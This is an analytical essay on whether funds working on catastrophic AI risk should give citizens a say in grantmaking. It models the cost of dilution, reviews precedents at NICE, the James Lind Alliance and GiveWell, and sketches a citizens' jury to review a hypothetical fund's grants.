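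If a fund failed to convince an assembly, the failure would be hard to interpret. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, to estimate the chances of various catastrophes and try to persuade one another. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Since people this well prepared couldn't agree, an assembly might remain unconvinced after six weekends even if the fund's reasons were good. Its agreement would also be weak evidence for those reasons if it had heard only from the fund's staff.

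### How much a fund could lose

A simple model shows which facts matter most. Suppose a fund lets participants allocate a share *f* of its budget, and they spend a share *p* of that money on the fund's mission and the rest on other causes. The fund believes a dollar spent on other causes does *r* times as much good as a dollar its staff would have spent on the mission. Participants may also choose mission grants that do more good per dollar than the staff's choices, by a fraction *g*.

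In the staff's hands, each opened dollar would have done one dollar's worth of good. In the participants' hands, the part that stays on the mission does *p*(1 + *g*) and the part that leaves does (1 − *p*)*r*. The net change for each dollar of the whole budget is therefore:

*f*[*p*(1 + *g*) + (1 − *p*)*r* − 1]

Suppose a $100 million fund lets participants allocate a tenth of its budget (*f* = 0.1). They keep 30% of that $10 million on the mission (*p* = 0.3), choose mission grants 20% more valuable than those staff would choose (*g* = 0.2), and spend the rest on things the fund considers a tenth as valuable (*r* = 0.1). The $3 million spent on the mission does as much good as $3.6 million granted by staff, and the other $7 million does as much as $0.7 million. The total is $4.3 million, so the fund loses $5.7 million in value. If participants had kept all the money on the mission, the fund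 would have gained $2 million.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *g* for a fund of this kind. The table shows the gain or loss on the same $10 million for other values, with *g* still at 0.2.

| Share kept on the mission | Other causes worth 0.1 | Other causes worth 0.5 | Other causes worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5.7 million | −$2.9 million | +$0.6 million |
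| 60% | −$2.4 million | −$0.8 million | +$1.2 million |
| 90% | +$0.9 million | +$1.3 million | +$1.8 million |
| 100% | +$2.0 million | +$2.0 million | +$2.0 million |

With the original values of *r* and *g*, participants have to spend about 82% of the money on the mission for the fund to break even. If they spend only 30% on it, their mission grants would have to do just over three times as much good as the staff's, and better judgement alone is unlikely to achieve that. A funder who fears dilution should therefore worry more about what participants are allowed to fund than about how well they choose.

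The model leaves out the cost of the process. An assembly like the Good Council might cost about $2 million to run, which would cancel the whole gain in the bottom row. Opening $50 million instead of $10 million would raise that gain to $10 million and barely change the cost, but it would also raise the most that the fund can lose. If participants spend $10 million on things the fund considers worthless, the fund loses 10% of its annual value, which it could probably afford once. It could lose more if they funded something harmful.

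The model also treats *r* as fixed, although diminishing returns should raise it as the mission gets more money. Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Under the simple logarithmic rule, the next dollar would now do about a sixth as much good as in 2024. If *r* was 0.1 in 2024 and nothing else had changed, it would be about 0.6 now, and the loss in the first example would fall from $5.7 million to $2.2 million. But far more people can now do useful safety work, and faster AI progress has made the problem more urgent, both of which push *r* back down.

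A foundation that spends only part of its money on catastrophic risks can instead gain from public input. Suppose it spends 10% of the $10 million on them and the rest on causes that do a tenth as much good per dollar. That does $1.9 million of good. The participants in the first example would do $4.3 million, so the foundation would gain $2.4 million by handing over the choice. The participants might well put less than 30% into catastrophic risks if nobody had told them this was the fund's purpose. Still, the OpenAI Foundation, which spends heavily on disease research and community programmes, has much less to lose from dilution than a specialist fund.

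### Whose values measure the loss

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still reject the result, because the model uses the fund's own opinion of other causes' value, which the critic disputes. Suppose the participants think that preventing malaria deaths now does twice as much good as the fund's AI grants. With *r* = 2, the same grants under the 30% split produce a gain of $7.6 million, which is larger than the original loss.

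The disagreement may be about facts as well as values. If the fund has overestimated the chance of an AI catastrophe tenfold, its mission grants do a tenth of the good it expects. Causes it valued at 0.1 are then as good as its own, and the first example becomes a small gain of $0.6 million. An error of this size is possible, since the superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of the specialists'.

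A funder can average its own value for *r* and the critic's, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If it gives a 30% chance to the critic's value of 2 and a 70% chance to its own value of 0.1, the average is 0.67 and the expected loss falls to about $1.7 million. It would break even if it gave the critic about a 43% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that one can measure both sides' values in the same units, which philosophers dispute. For example, if the critic thinks that a life saved today matters more than any number of possible future lives, it isn't obvious what exchange rate the funder should use.

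The critic's reply also applies to the participants. Replacing the funder's *r* with the panel's only changes who decides what counts as a loss. A panel can be just as wrong as a donor about what matters, and its members have their own loyalties. Nearly all the known recipients of the Good Council's money worked mainly in Austria, and a citizen of a poorer country could object to that as reasonably as an AI safety researcher could.

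Critics who rely on the all-affected principle think people should have a say even if they would choose worse grants. One forum commenter replied by citing independent central banks. Many democracies don't let voters control interest rates because elected politicians would be tempted to cut them before an election, and few people call this illegitimate. The comparison helps foundations less than it seems to, because a legislature usually sets a central bank's goal and can change the law if the bank performs badly. Private foundations choose their own goals, and no legislature reviews how well they pursue them.

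### Whether outsiders would correct mistakes

The case for sharing control is strongest if outsiders notice what a small group misses, because that raises *g* and may reveal a badly mistaken *r*. Cremer and Kemp take their idea of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that large and varied groups make better decisions than small expert ones. Landemore relies partly on a simulation that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Simulated problem-solvers searched a ring of numbers for the highest one, each using its own search rule and stopping when the rule found nothing higher. Teams of randomly chosen solvers usually beat teams of the best individual solvers, because the best ones had similar rules and stopped in the same places.

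This resembles the reformers' worry about shared blind spots among AI risk funders. But the simulated solvers shared a goal and could tell at once when one of them had found a higher number. Members of an assembly judging AI safety grants may disagree about the goal, and if one of them has a better idea, the others may not recognise it for years, or ever.

The real cases of correction also depended on recognisable knowledge. Residents in Denver knew that local shopkeepers cashed welfare cheques, young people in Camden knew who would stay away from a youth service, and the Happier Lives Institute had found a pattern in data that GiveWell could check. For AI risk, nurses might know that their hospital couldn't run for a day without its computers, and former employees of an AI company might know which safety tests their managers ignored. Such people could greatly improve grants on disaster preparation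 or company practices, but would probably add less to a choice between two methods of detecting deception in an AI system.

The superforecasters came from outside AI, so their low estimates of extinction risk may be a useful correction to a field that selects for worried people. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the shorter-term predictions, it found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. This shows that a good forecasting record in other fields doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI, though the superforecasters could still be right about extinction, since fast progress might turn out to be safe.

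Ordinary citizens might also share a bias, which would undermine results such as Condorcet's theorem. One forum commenter described the typical person in the world as religious and nationalist, and expected that person to care less about AI and engineered viruses. Another commenter saw no connection between those beliefs and how well someone judges which existential risks are most severe. Neither had data. A more likely source of bias is that people find it easier to picture disasters they have seen, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

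The claim that participation makes hits-based giving impossible depends on how participants decide. Suppose each of nine people independently has a one-in-three chance of liking an odd proposal:

| Who decides | Chance that the odd proposal gets money |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 33% |
| A majority of the nine | 14% |
| Nine people with separate budgets | 97% |

Majority voting favours conventional proposals over unusual ones. If each of nine citizens had a two-in-three chance of liking a proposal, the majority would fund it 86% of the time. If the nine had separate budgets instead, they would back more long shots than a single programme officer. But at least one of them would almost certainly fund any harmful proposal that a third of people found attractive, so someone would need the power to stop such grants.

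A small group of funders may also neglect work on catastrophic risks that the public would support. The OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving's main donor both owe their wealth to technology companies, which may make them slow to support work that would hold the industry back. Members of the public have less to lose if the industry slows, and Labow reports that 64% of adults think AI is developing too quickly, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly. Given a budget for preventing catastrophes, they might spend more on campaigns for regulation and less on technical research. Specialists disagree about whether that would make a catastrophe less likely, but the money would still go toward the risk the fund exists to reduce.

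## Designing public input for an AI risk fund

A fund that wants public input without giving up its mission has to decide which questions to put to citizens and which to leave to specialists. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) sorts what an assembly on AI might do into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution followed agreed norms. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share. In an emergency officials have to act quickly, but an assembly can decide in advance what limits they must work within.

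Xiyue argues from the nature of the tasks and has little evidence from trials. The main example, France's climate convention, is awkward because the government rejected or altered most of its proposals. But dividing the tasks between specialists and citizens is sensible, and the division carries over to grantmaking fairly easily. Specialists should judge whether a method can detect deception in an AI system, whether a team can carry it out and whether the results would help an attacker. Citizens can judge whether the fund may pay for lobbying or take money from AI companies, and how much risk to bystanders a grant may carry. They can also set conditions for very fast grants, such as a maximum size and a ban on grants to friends of staff.

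### Separating values from facts

Many questions mix the two. Suppose a fund has $10 million for one of two programmes. Specialists estimate that the first would cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million, and that the second would cut the chance of a pandemic killing 100 million people by 1 in 100,000. If the fund counts only people now alive, the first would save 800 lives on average and the second 1,000.

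Counting deaths leaves out later generations, so the fund asks citizens how many disasters killing 100 million people each would be as bad as one killing all eight billion. If they answer 80, they are counting only the deaths, and the fund should choose the pandemic programme. If they answer more than 100, it should choose the extinction programme. Citizens therefore decide how much future generations matter and leave the probability estimates to specialists.

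The specialists' errors may matter more than the citizens' values. If the specialists have overestimated the extinction programme's effect tenfold, the citizens' answer would have to exceed 1,000 to justify the programme. The specialists' own values also influence their estimates, for example when they decide how much evidence to require before counting a benefit.

### Public values and expert appraisal at NICE

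Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what treatments to pay for, has tried to separate the two kinds of judgement. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council because its expert advisers, as NICE put it, had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on patients. The Council's 30 members roughly matched the population and served for three years, with a third leaving each year. NICE barred doctors, nurses and representatives of patient groups and lobbies from joining, according to The BMJ.

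Members met for two or three days at a time, heard experts with different views and produced a report. NICE invited public comments on the report, and its board then decided what to do. The Council had no direct input into guidance on any particular treatment, as NICE's then chair explained in a talk (Haslam (2016), in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*).

In January 2006 NICE asked the Council about the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. The same money might save more people later, for example by treating high blood pressure. After three days, 21 of the 27 members present wanted NICE to apply the rule in exceptional cases, and the other six wanted NICE never to apply it, according to NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006).

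The board declined to adopt the rule in 2008 and published its reasons. Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011), in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*, quote its argument that NICE must also consider anonymous patients who "do not necessarily have people to argue their case". An AI risk fund would make much the same argument about the victims of a disaster that has not happened yet. The vote is a warning to such a fund, because more than three-quarters of a well-briefed group still wanted to favour an identifiable person in some cases.

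The Council's influence is hard to trace. In January 2009 NICE told its committees that they could approve some life-extending drugs for dying patients at more than the usual £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of healthy life gained. NICE approved one kidney cancer drug at about £50,000. The Council had wanted a change in this direction, although NICE treated it as a separate matter. *Reframing citizen deliberation* (2022), a chapter in *Citizens at the Centre*, a book about the Council's first four meetings, concludes that NICE found uses for the Council's reports, but that anyone looking in them for a reasoned account of ordinary people's values would be disappointed.

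NICE's explanations also became less informative. In 2020 it replaced the document that set out its social values. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, compared the new text with the 2008 edition and found that the share about procedure rose from 15% to 45%, while the share about the grounds for decisions fell from 50% to 32%.

A programme called NICE Listens has replaced the Council. It recruits new people for each topic, and its three dialogues have involved 28, 23 and 56 members of the public, according to NICE. The largest dialogue was about which topics NICE should cover, and took about 14 hours over five workshops in late 2023. NICE awarded a £131,180 contract that appears to be for this dialogue. According to Thinks Insight & Strategy's *NICE Listens* (2024), the participants wanted NICE to prefer direct effects and "quick wins", which would count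 against work on distant catastrophes. But they also thought that a shortage of evidence was no reason to neglect a serious need, which would count in favour of such work.

This arrangement suits medicine better than AI risk. Drug trials give NICE's committees a fair idea of what a treatment does, but an AI risk fund has no comparable evidence. A national sample works for NICE because the British public pays for the health service and uses it, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect everyone in the world. NICE is also a public body, and ministers can change its instructions if it persistently ignores the public.

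### Patients and clinicians ranking research questions

The James Lind Alliance, founded in Britain in 2003, brings the public much closer to particular funding decisions. It sets up partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important research questions about a condition. Each partnership surveys people with experience of the condition and sorts the replies into a longlist of 40 to 70 questions. It checks that research has not already answered them, then uses a second survey to cut the list to 20 or 30. A workshop chooses the final ten. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 100 partnerships had used the method by 2020.

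Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many of these priorities had received funding. They interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships, and concluded that the lists often led to new studies but that funders responded mainly to priorities that fitted their own remit and values. Inviting funders to the meetings was not enough to win their support. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) checked the results more systematically by mapping British grants for childhood cancer research against 23 priorities that one partnership had agreed. An outsider could do the same for any funder that publishes both its priorities and its grants.

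The method is difficult to apply to AI risk because a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no patients to take part. It could still work for disaster preparation, where hospital managers and electricity engineers could fill the patients' role and AI researchers could fill the clinicians' role.

Researchers may also refuse to join a partnership. Doctors disagree about chronic Lyme disease, and the patients' organisation in the Lyme disease partnership could not persuade any clinical researchers to join the steering group. Seven years later, no British research had addressed the partnership's priorities. AI researchers who think that talk of extinction is nonsense might also refuse to take part, leaving only people who already agree.

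### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell has to decide how much preventing a death is worth compared with raising a poor person's income. Its staff used to supply the figures, called moral weights. In 2019 it gave the research organisation IDinsight $474,374 to ask people like those its charities serve how they would make this comparison, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*.

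Interviewers asked about 1,820 people in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya how much they would pay for a medicine that cut their risk of dying over ten years from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. They also asked people to choose between programmes, such as one that saved six children and gave $1,000 to each of five families, and one that saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of ten families. The table shows the resulting values, in years of doubled consumption for one person.

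| Source of the weight | Preventing the death of a child under 5 | Preventing the death of someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice of programme | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, after the survey | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (malaria deaths) | 117 | 83 |

GiveWell doubled its weight for young children partly because of the survey, but its *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that the new weights had no major effect on how it allocated money that year. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* claims more strongly that the survey led GiveWell to put more money into health charities and may have made GiveWell one of the world's most democratic private foundations.

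To compare deaths at different ages in 2020, GiveWell gave 60% of the weight to the answers of about 70 of its largest donors, 30% to years of life lost, and 10% to a staff member's figures (GiveWell 2020). Years of life lost is a standard measure, which GiveWell also used to represent the results of an African survey of 1,820 people living in poverty. The donors' answers therefore counted at least twice as much as the survey responses. The survey had more influence on the comparison between health and income, where GiveWell kept the value it had adopted in 2019.

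GiveWell had good reasons to be cautious. About 38% of respondents always chose to save children's lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. When interviewers asked whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk of death, 34% answered correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. In an earlier pilot, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. The new methods IDinsight tested in Kenya and India in 2025 did no better.

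An AI risk fund would ask about smaller probabilities than these, and about a disaster nobody has experienced, while the people in the survey knew poverty and illness firsthand. A panel with several days to learn would probably handle such questions better than people in a single interview. The fund should still avoid questions that depend on comparing tiny risks, and should ask important questions twice with different numbers to see whether the answers change sensibly.

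### Four designs

The table compares four ways for a fund of $100 million a year to involve the public. The costs are rough estimates.

| Design | What it adds to accountability | Risk of dilution | Yearly cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel on values, with comply or explain | The fund must answer advice in public, but can refuse it without penalty | Moderate if the fund follows the advice | $0.2–2 million | None for single grants |
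| Panel choosing among proposals that experts have screened | Binding choices from a list that others drew up | Low | $0.2–0.4 million | Three to six weeks a round |
| Separate $5 million budget for communities harmed by AI | Binding choices over that budget only | Certain, but capped at 5% of the fund | $0.3–0.5 million, plus the grants | None for other grants |
| Citizens' jury reviewing past grants | Questioning, and a consequence if the fund agrees to one | Very low | About $0.6 million | None |

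A values panel would be cheapest if it resembled NICE Listens, whose contract came to roughly $170,000, and most expensive if it resembled Austria's Good Council. It would help with questions that staff now settle by themselves, such as how to weigh extinction against smaller disasters. But the fund could reject the panel's advice, as NICE rejected its Citizens Council's advice on the rule of rescue, and the Irish experiment suggests that doing so would cause the fund little harm.

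Letting citizens choose among screened proposals gives them real power and keeps grants within the fund's mission. But on technical research, the panel would mostly follow whoever explained the proposals best. A panel that meets monthly would also be too slow for a fund that approves grants in 12 days.

The separate budget would go to people such as benefit claimants whom faulty software has wrongly accused of fraud, or workers whose employers monitor them with AI. If the fund thinks their grants do a tenth as much good per dollar as its own, it gives up $4.5 million of value a year by setting aside the $5 million. In return, it may hear early about ways AI systems fail. Some funders will think this worthwhile, but the budget becomes a bribe if the fund expects these groups to stop criticising how it spends the other $95 million.

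A review jury can't recover money already spent, but it doesn't delay grants or divert them to other causes. It is probably the best place to start for a fund that values both speed and its mission.

### A review jury for a $100 million fund

Suppose a fund called Breakwater makes 120 grants a year on catastrophic AI risk and publishes its full rationale for each. Every year a citizens' jury reviews some of the grants made two years earlier, since their first results are in by then.

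Under its **mandate**, the jury must decide whether Breakwater followed its published strategy for each grant, published reasons that match its internal notes, handled conflicts of interest properly and reported honestly on its forecasts. It must also decide whether the grant exposed outsiders to a risk that the jurors think unreasonable. The jury may not change the mission or rule on scientific disputes. Two specialists, one chosen by Breakwater and one by its critics, help the jury with technical points.

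An outside auditor picks 24 of the 120 grants at random and adds the three largest, along with six rejected proposals from applicants who agree to take part. If 12 of the 120 grants had a serious flaw, such as a hidden conflict of interest, the random sample would include at least one about 94% of the time. If only three did, the chance would be about 50%.

The jury has 36 members, six from each of six countries. The organisers draw the countries by lot, giving more populous countries a higher chance, and then recruit jurors in each by lottery. Each national group examines four of the random grants and one rejected application in its own language, and the whole jury discusses the three largest grants through interpreters. Employees of AI companies, campaigners on AI, grantees and applicants can't serve. Thirty-six people can't represent the world, but a new draw each year brings in other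 countries and keeps jurors from growing close to the staff. The organisers would have to draw a replacement for any country where jurors might face pressure from their government.

| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| January | The auditor draws the sample |
| February | The organisers recruit jurors, and an independent oversight group checks the briefings |
| March and April | The jury holds eight online sessions of three hours |
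| May | The jury publishes its findings |
| July | Breakwater publishes its reply |
| September | The jury meets once more and votes on the reply |
| October | Breakwater's trustees set the next budget |

The September vote gives the jury its power. Before the first session, Breakwater hands $5 million of the next year's money to an independent trustee. If at least 24 jurors find the reply inadequate, the trustee gives the money to another fund, chosen by lot from three that Breakwater named in advance. Otherwise Breakwater gets it back. Either way, the money pays for work on catastrophic AI risk. If the other fund's grants did 20% less good, that work would lose the equivalent of $1 million in grants, but Breakwater's staff would lose control of the full $5 million, a twentieth of their budget.

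The **budget** might be as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Jurors' fees ($150 for each of nine sessions) | $48,600 |
| Recruitment, moderators and report | $260,000 |
| Interpreting and translation | $120,000 |
| Specialist advisers and a security reviewer | $60,000 |
| Oversight group and outside evaluation | $50,000 |
| Staff time (20 hours on each of 33 files) | $66,000 |
| **Total** | **$604,600** |

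The jury would cost 0.6% of the fund, so it would be worth the money if it made the remaining grants about 0.6% more effective. That seems achievable, although nobody has tested such a jury.

Breakwater publishes the list of sampled grants, the briefings, the findings and any dissent. If a grant is too dangerous to describe, the security reviewer reads the whole file and tells the jury only whether the secrecy is justified and whether the rest of the file is in order. Breakwater also publishes the number and total value of the grants whose details it withheld.

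Breakwater has a **duty to respond** to each finding separately. Within 60 days it must either accept the finding, naming a person and a date for the change, or explain why it disagrees. The next year's jury receives these responses and checks whether Breakwater kept its promises.

### How an outsider could tell that it was failing

The fund's staff know the grants best, so they will write most of the briefings, and a briefing can be slanted even if every sentence in it is accurate. In NICE's most recent dialogue, an oversight group of patients, academics, industry representatives and others reviewed each stage but did not write the report, according to Denegri in *How NICE is ensuring its topic prioritisation decisions are grounded*. Outsiders can check whether any named critic approved Breakwater's briefings and how much speaking time critics had. Surveying jurors before and after also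 helps to detect slant. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes plans to use such surveys at an American public assembly on AI risk to measure what members learned. If jurors learned a lot about the dangers of AI but nothing about the reasons to doubt them, the briefings were probably slanted.

AI companies and campaigners may both try to influence the jury, most easily through the firm that runs it. Outsiders should check that firm's other clients and whether the findings repeat phrases from a lobby group's submission. It is also suspicious if jurors criticise nearly every grant for regulation campaigns and none to researchers with company ties, or the reverse, though one year's sample is too small to prove much. It would be safer if Breakwater didn't hire the firm itself. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes the option of an expert body with its own money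 that commissions public deliberation on AI. Several funds could pay for such a body together.

Outsiders seldom see a leak of a sensitive proposal directly, unless its details appear in the press or in a competitor's application. But they can see its effects if security researchers apply less often or the fund withholds a growing share of its grants from review.

Delay is easier to measure, because the fund can publish the median days between application and decision. A review jury shouldn't add to the delay, but staff who expect to be questioned two years later may start writing paperwork to protect themselves. If a panel chooses the grants, outsiders should also watch what share of the money goes through the emergency route, since a share that rises every year is a sign that staff are avoiding the panel.

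The oldest complaint about public consultation is that it is done for show. When NICE announced its Citizens Council in 2002, the head of the Patients Association told The BMJ that many people could see it as "a toothless tiger". A fund may be consulting for show if it accepts only recommendations that require no sacrifice or that it had already planned, which outsiders can check against its earlier strategy documents. A fund can make this check easier by forecasting its own response. Before the 2019 survey results came in, GiveWell recorded a 35% chance that at least four staff members would change one of their moral weights by 25% or more because of them. A fund that sees only a 2% chance of changing anything should not spend money on a consultation.

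### The choice that stays closed

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the jury can't discuss whether to spend $100 million a year on AI catastrophes or on malaria, which matters more than whether 24 grants followed the rules. By inviting people to argue about the rules, Breakwater may even make it look as if they have approved its mission.

NICE's Citizens Council also had no power to move health money to schools, but an elected parliament sets that limit, whereas a donor chose Breakwater's mission.

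A better reply is to let outsiders test the mission against evidence. Breakwater can publish in advance what would make it shrink or abandon its work on AI. For example, it might promise to halve its spending if governments began spending $20 billion a year on the same problems, or if most of its dated predictions about dangerous AI abilities had failed by 2030. The jury could then check whether these conditions had been met, without having to take a position on malaria, and critics could argue that the conditions were too easy to avoid.

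This would catch a mission that rests on a factual mistake, but it would not settle a disagreement about values. No condition on the list would satisfy someone who thinks that people dying now should always come first. They would have to persuade the donor to let an assembly choose the cause before setting up a fund, or persuade legislators to change the tax and charity laws that leave the choice to donors.
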